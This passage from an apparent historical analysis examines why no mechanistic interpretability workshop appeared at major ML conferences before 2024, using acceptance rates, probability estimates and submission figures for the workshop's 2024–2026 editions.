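
The list of workshops announced for NeurIPS 2022 included none on interpretability, and this is the hardest row in the table to explain by a shortage of slots. Sedghi and colleagues accepted 59% of proposals, the highest rate in the table. They had received 25 fewer proposals than the previous year's chairs, and the separate online day gave them extra room. In 2023 the rate fell to 35%, but the chairs accepted two interpretability workshops.

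The later rows show the same pattern. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 27% of proposals were accepted, including a second edition of ATTRIB and *Interpretable AI: Past, Present and Future*. For December 2026, NeurIPS (2026) lists five interpretability workshops across its three host cities, among them *Interpretability as a Science* and *Interpretability for Discovery*. The programme has grown considerably, so more workshops on any subject would be unsurprising. Still, interpretability researchers gained workshop places in the years when competition was strongest.

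A low acceptance rate could still have stopped a particular proposal. If the NeurIPS chairs had received one interpretability proposal of average quality in 2022, they would have rejected it with a probability of 41%, so the lack of a dedicated workshop that year could easily have resulted from a single failed attempt. If they had received three such proposals and judged each independently, the chance of rejecting all three would have been only about 7%.

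The same reasoning applies to a group that kept trying. Suppose it sent an average proposal to each of the five programmes from NeurIPS 2021 to NeurIPS 2023 in the table. Multiplying the five rejection rates gives the chance that it failed every time:

$$0.54 \times 0.58 \times 0.41 \times 0.49 \times 0.65 \approx 0.04.$$

Newcomers with little organising experience would have had below-average chances. But even if their chance was half the average each time, the probability of failing all five times would have been only about 26%. These figures are rough because the decisions were not really independent. Tristan Naumann was a NeurIPS workshop chair in 2021 and 2022, and Hsuan-Tien Lin in 2022 and 2023, so a chair who disliked a subject could have voted against it twice.

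Bad luck in a crowded competition is therefore a poor explanation for a gap of several years. Selection could still explain the gap if the chairs consistently disliked the subject. That is unlikely for interpretability in general, since ICML's chairs accepted workshops on explanation, but there is no similar evidence for mechanistic interpretability.

### Rejected, or never proposed

In addition to the 223 proposals rejected at NeurIPS, ICLR rejected 26 in 2022 and 25 in 2023. The conferences do not publish rejected proposals, so outsiders do not know whether any of these 274 were about interpretability.

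From 2021 to 2023, the NeurIPS chairs sent proposers only a short summary of how reviewers had seen their proposal, not the reviews themselves. Salim and colleagues released the reviewers' comments in 2024, but only to the proposers. When the chairs had to choose between proposals on similar topics, they sometimes offered to pass a rejected one to the organisers of the accepted one, who could then use parts of it. An interpretability proposal might have become part of a workshop on trustworthy machine learning in this way, and the programme would not show it.

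Testimony from organisers could settle the matter, but nobody seems to have written publicly about a rejected proposal for an interpretability workshop in these years. This is weak evidence that few proposals were rejected. Circuits researchers discussed many things in public, including their irritation with peer review, and they would naturally have mentioned a rejection by NeurIPS when debating whether to engage with academia. But people often keep rejections to themselves, and a team that planned to try again had good reason to do so.

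Each year the chairs named the subjects on which they had received many proposals, and they never mentioned interpretability or explanation. Goldenberg and colleagues listed federated learning, reinforcement learning, privacy, fairness and causality in 2021. Sedghi and colleagues repeated these in 2022 and added NLP. In 2023, Lin and colleagues listed language models, privacy, fairness, causality and links between machine learning and other fields. The chairs would probably have noticed a dozen proposals for interpretability workshops, but one or two could easily have gone unmentioned.

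The chairs also expected teams with good but rejected proposals to revise them and submit them to other conferences. A general interpretability proposal that NeurIPS rejected in the summer of 2022 could have been resubmitted to ICLR or ICML in 2023, but neither hosted such a workshop. It might instead have developed into ATTRIB or XAI in Action at NeurIPS in 2023, though there is no sign that either began as a rejected proposal.

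None of this rules out one or two rejected workshop proposals, but it fits a lack of proposals better than a long series of rejections. Some circuits researchers had reasons not to propose a workshop, since they were content with the forums or worried about publishing at all.

Timing may also have mattered. The two best-known circuits papers to appear in a main track were presented at ICLR in early May 2023, the same week as the MIT meeting. NeurIPS workshop proposals were due on 31 May, so anyone who left either event wanting to start a workshop had under four weeks to assemble a team and secure speakers. The next two chances were ICLR and ICML in 2024.

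### The ICML workshop of July 2024

The first workshop dedicated to mechanistic interpretability took place at ICML in Vienna on 27 July 2024. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Barez, Chan and colleagues, lists three talks, two poster sessions and a panel. The organisers complained on the workshop's site (ICML, 2024) that industry and academic researchers worked in "relatively disparate circles", each with slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two together.

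The organising team would have met most of the criteria that an earlier team might have failed. Its seven members came from six institutions, none of them Anthropic: Oxford, Tel Aviv University, Berkeley, MIT, Google DeepMind and a small research group called Pr(Ai)²R. Lawrence Chan, Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger had all published in main conference tracks.

The organisers also had much more to cite. As evidence of rapid progress, they named 12 works that had worked out how a model does something or explained a puzzle about networks in general. They dated one to 2021, three to 2022, seven to 2023 and one to 2024. A team writing a proposal for ICML in February 2022 could have cited the 2021 work and perhaps some of the older work on image models. The sample is small, and people who write proposals like to cite recent papers, but it suggests that the case for a workshop was far easier to make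 in early 2024 than two years before.

Nanda called the workshop a lagging indicator of the field's growing academic legitimacy, meaning that the field first earned respect through its papers and the chairs' acceptance followed. The workshop came 14 months after the circuits community's first main-track papers, which supports this view. However, Nanda had an interest in presenting the field as newly respectable. A workshop can also help a field win recognition, and because ICML's criteria favoured emerging topics, a bold team could have used one that way.

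The call for papers invited new research of four or eight pages, as well as negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials, clearer explanations of existing ideas and position papers. Until then, researchers had posted much of this material on forums and personal websites. The organisers allowed submissions that were under review elsewhere or had appeared at another workshop, but not work that a conference or journal had already published. They decided on submissions in 25 days and offered $1,750 in prizes.

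The organisers received 143 papers and accepted 93 of them, or 65%. The number of submissions was more than three times the average for a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and more than twice the number BlackboxNLP received in 2023. First prize went to a paper on how language models represent categories and hierarchies of concepts geometrically. Third prize went to one that applied statistical hypothesis tests to claims about circuits. The forum critics of Wang and colleagues' paper had wanted more checks of this kind.

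The speakers were David Bau, Asma Ghandeharioun and Chris Olah, who spoke remotely. Naomi Saphra joined Geiger, Stella Biderman and Arthur Conmy on the panel, so people from NLP interpretability and the circuits community appeared together, as they had at BlackboxNLP the previous December. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite this workshop as their example of the mechanistic community creating its own venues. The evening social was still by invitation only.

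### How much of the demand existed in 2023

The workshop returned twice and grew each time. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the second edition attracted over 600 people. The submission figures come from *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* by Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), the programme chairs of the third edition.

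| Edition | Submissions | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, July 2024 | 143 | 93 accepted |
| NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | More than 600 attendees |
| ICML, July 2026 | 801 | 59 rejected before review; about 200 places for posters in the room |

Most of the growth in these numbers came after 2024, and some of it has little to do with how many people were studying circuits in 2022. The numbers therefore don't prove that a large community had been waiting for a workshop since 2021.

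AI writing tools probably account for part of the growth in submissions. In 2024, about 9% of submissions (roughly 13 papers) had a single author. By 2026, 24% did (nearly 200 papers), and one person was first author on six submissions. Arditi and colleagues ran every paper and review through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They found that such text had become more common with each edition, and that single-author papers contained more of it than average. They sometimes read an abstract three times and still could not tell what it claimed. The 59 papers they rejected before review had incomprehensible abstracts or obviously invented references.

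Almost all reviews in 2024 read as human-written, but by 2026 the detector classified 17% as entirely AI-written. Arditi and colleagues found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one clearly human-written review and at least one clearly AI-written review. Scores in the AI reviews averaged 1.38 points higher. Acceptance figures are therefore becoming a less reliable measure of serious work too, although more than 90% of the papers the chairs chose as spotlights were mostly human-written.

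AI tools cannot explain all of the growth. Excluding single-author papers, submissions still rose from about 130 to about 610, more than fourfold. This calculation is crude, because some single authors wrote good papers unaided and some teams relied heavily on AI. Pangram measures only writing style, so it cannot show whether AI did the research. Arditi and colleagues think the field's natural expansion and AI tools both contributed, and they do not try to separate their effects. The major AI conferences grew roughly exponentially over the same period.

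Relabeling also added to submissions at mechanistic interpretability workshops. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how NLP researchers increasingly adopted the word "mechanistic" as the field attracted students and grants. A study of neurons that would have gone to BlackboxNLP in 2021 might go to a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2026, without any increase in the amount of research.

The 143 submissions of 2024 are a better guide to earlier demand. People then used AI tools for little more than polishing drafts and discussing ideas, and the deadline was less than six months after ATTRIB. But even these submissions include a good deal of new research. Anthropic's sparse autoencoder study of October 2023 set off what Saphra and Wiegreffe call a flurry of follow-up work. They cite 11 examples, all from 2024, and at least one of them appeared at the Vienna workshop, whose organisers had said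 they were particularly keen on such papers. Authors could not have submitted this follow-up work to a workshop in 2022, or even in the summer of 2023.

In December 2023, ATTRIB and BlackboxNLP together accepted at least 15 papers on circuits or other internal components, about half as many papers as an average NeurIPS workshop had accepted in 2022. Besides these, a dedicated workshop would have drawn papers from SoLaR and other hosts, and some of the work that researchers had posted only on forums. It could probably have filled a day, though with fewer than 93 papers.

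There is much less evidence for 2021 and 2022. The 2021 debugging workshop had only a few papers that were mechanistic even in the broad sense, and the 2022 NeurIPS workshops had at most a handful of known circuits papers. Judging by the size of ICML's explainable-AI workshop, a general interpretability workshop would have had plenty of material in either year, but one devoted to reverse-engineering networks might have had too few papers to fill a poster session.
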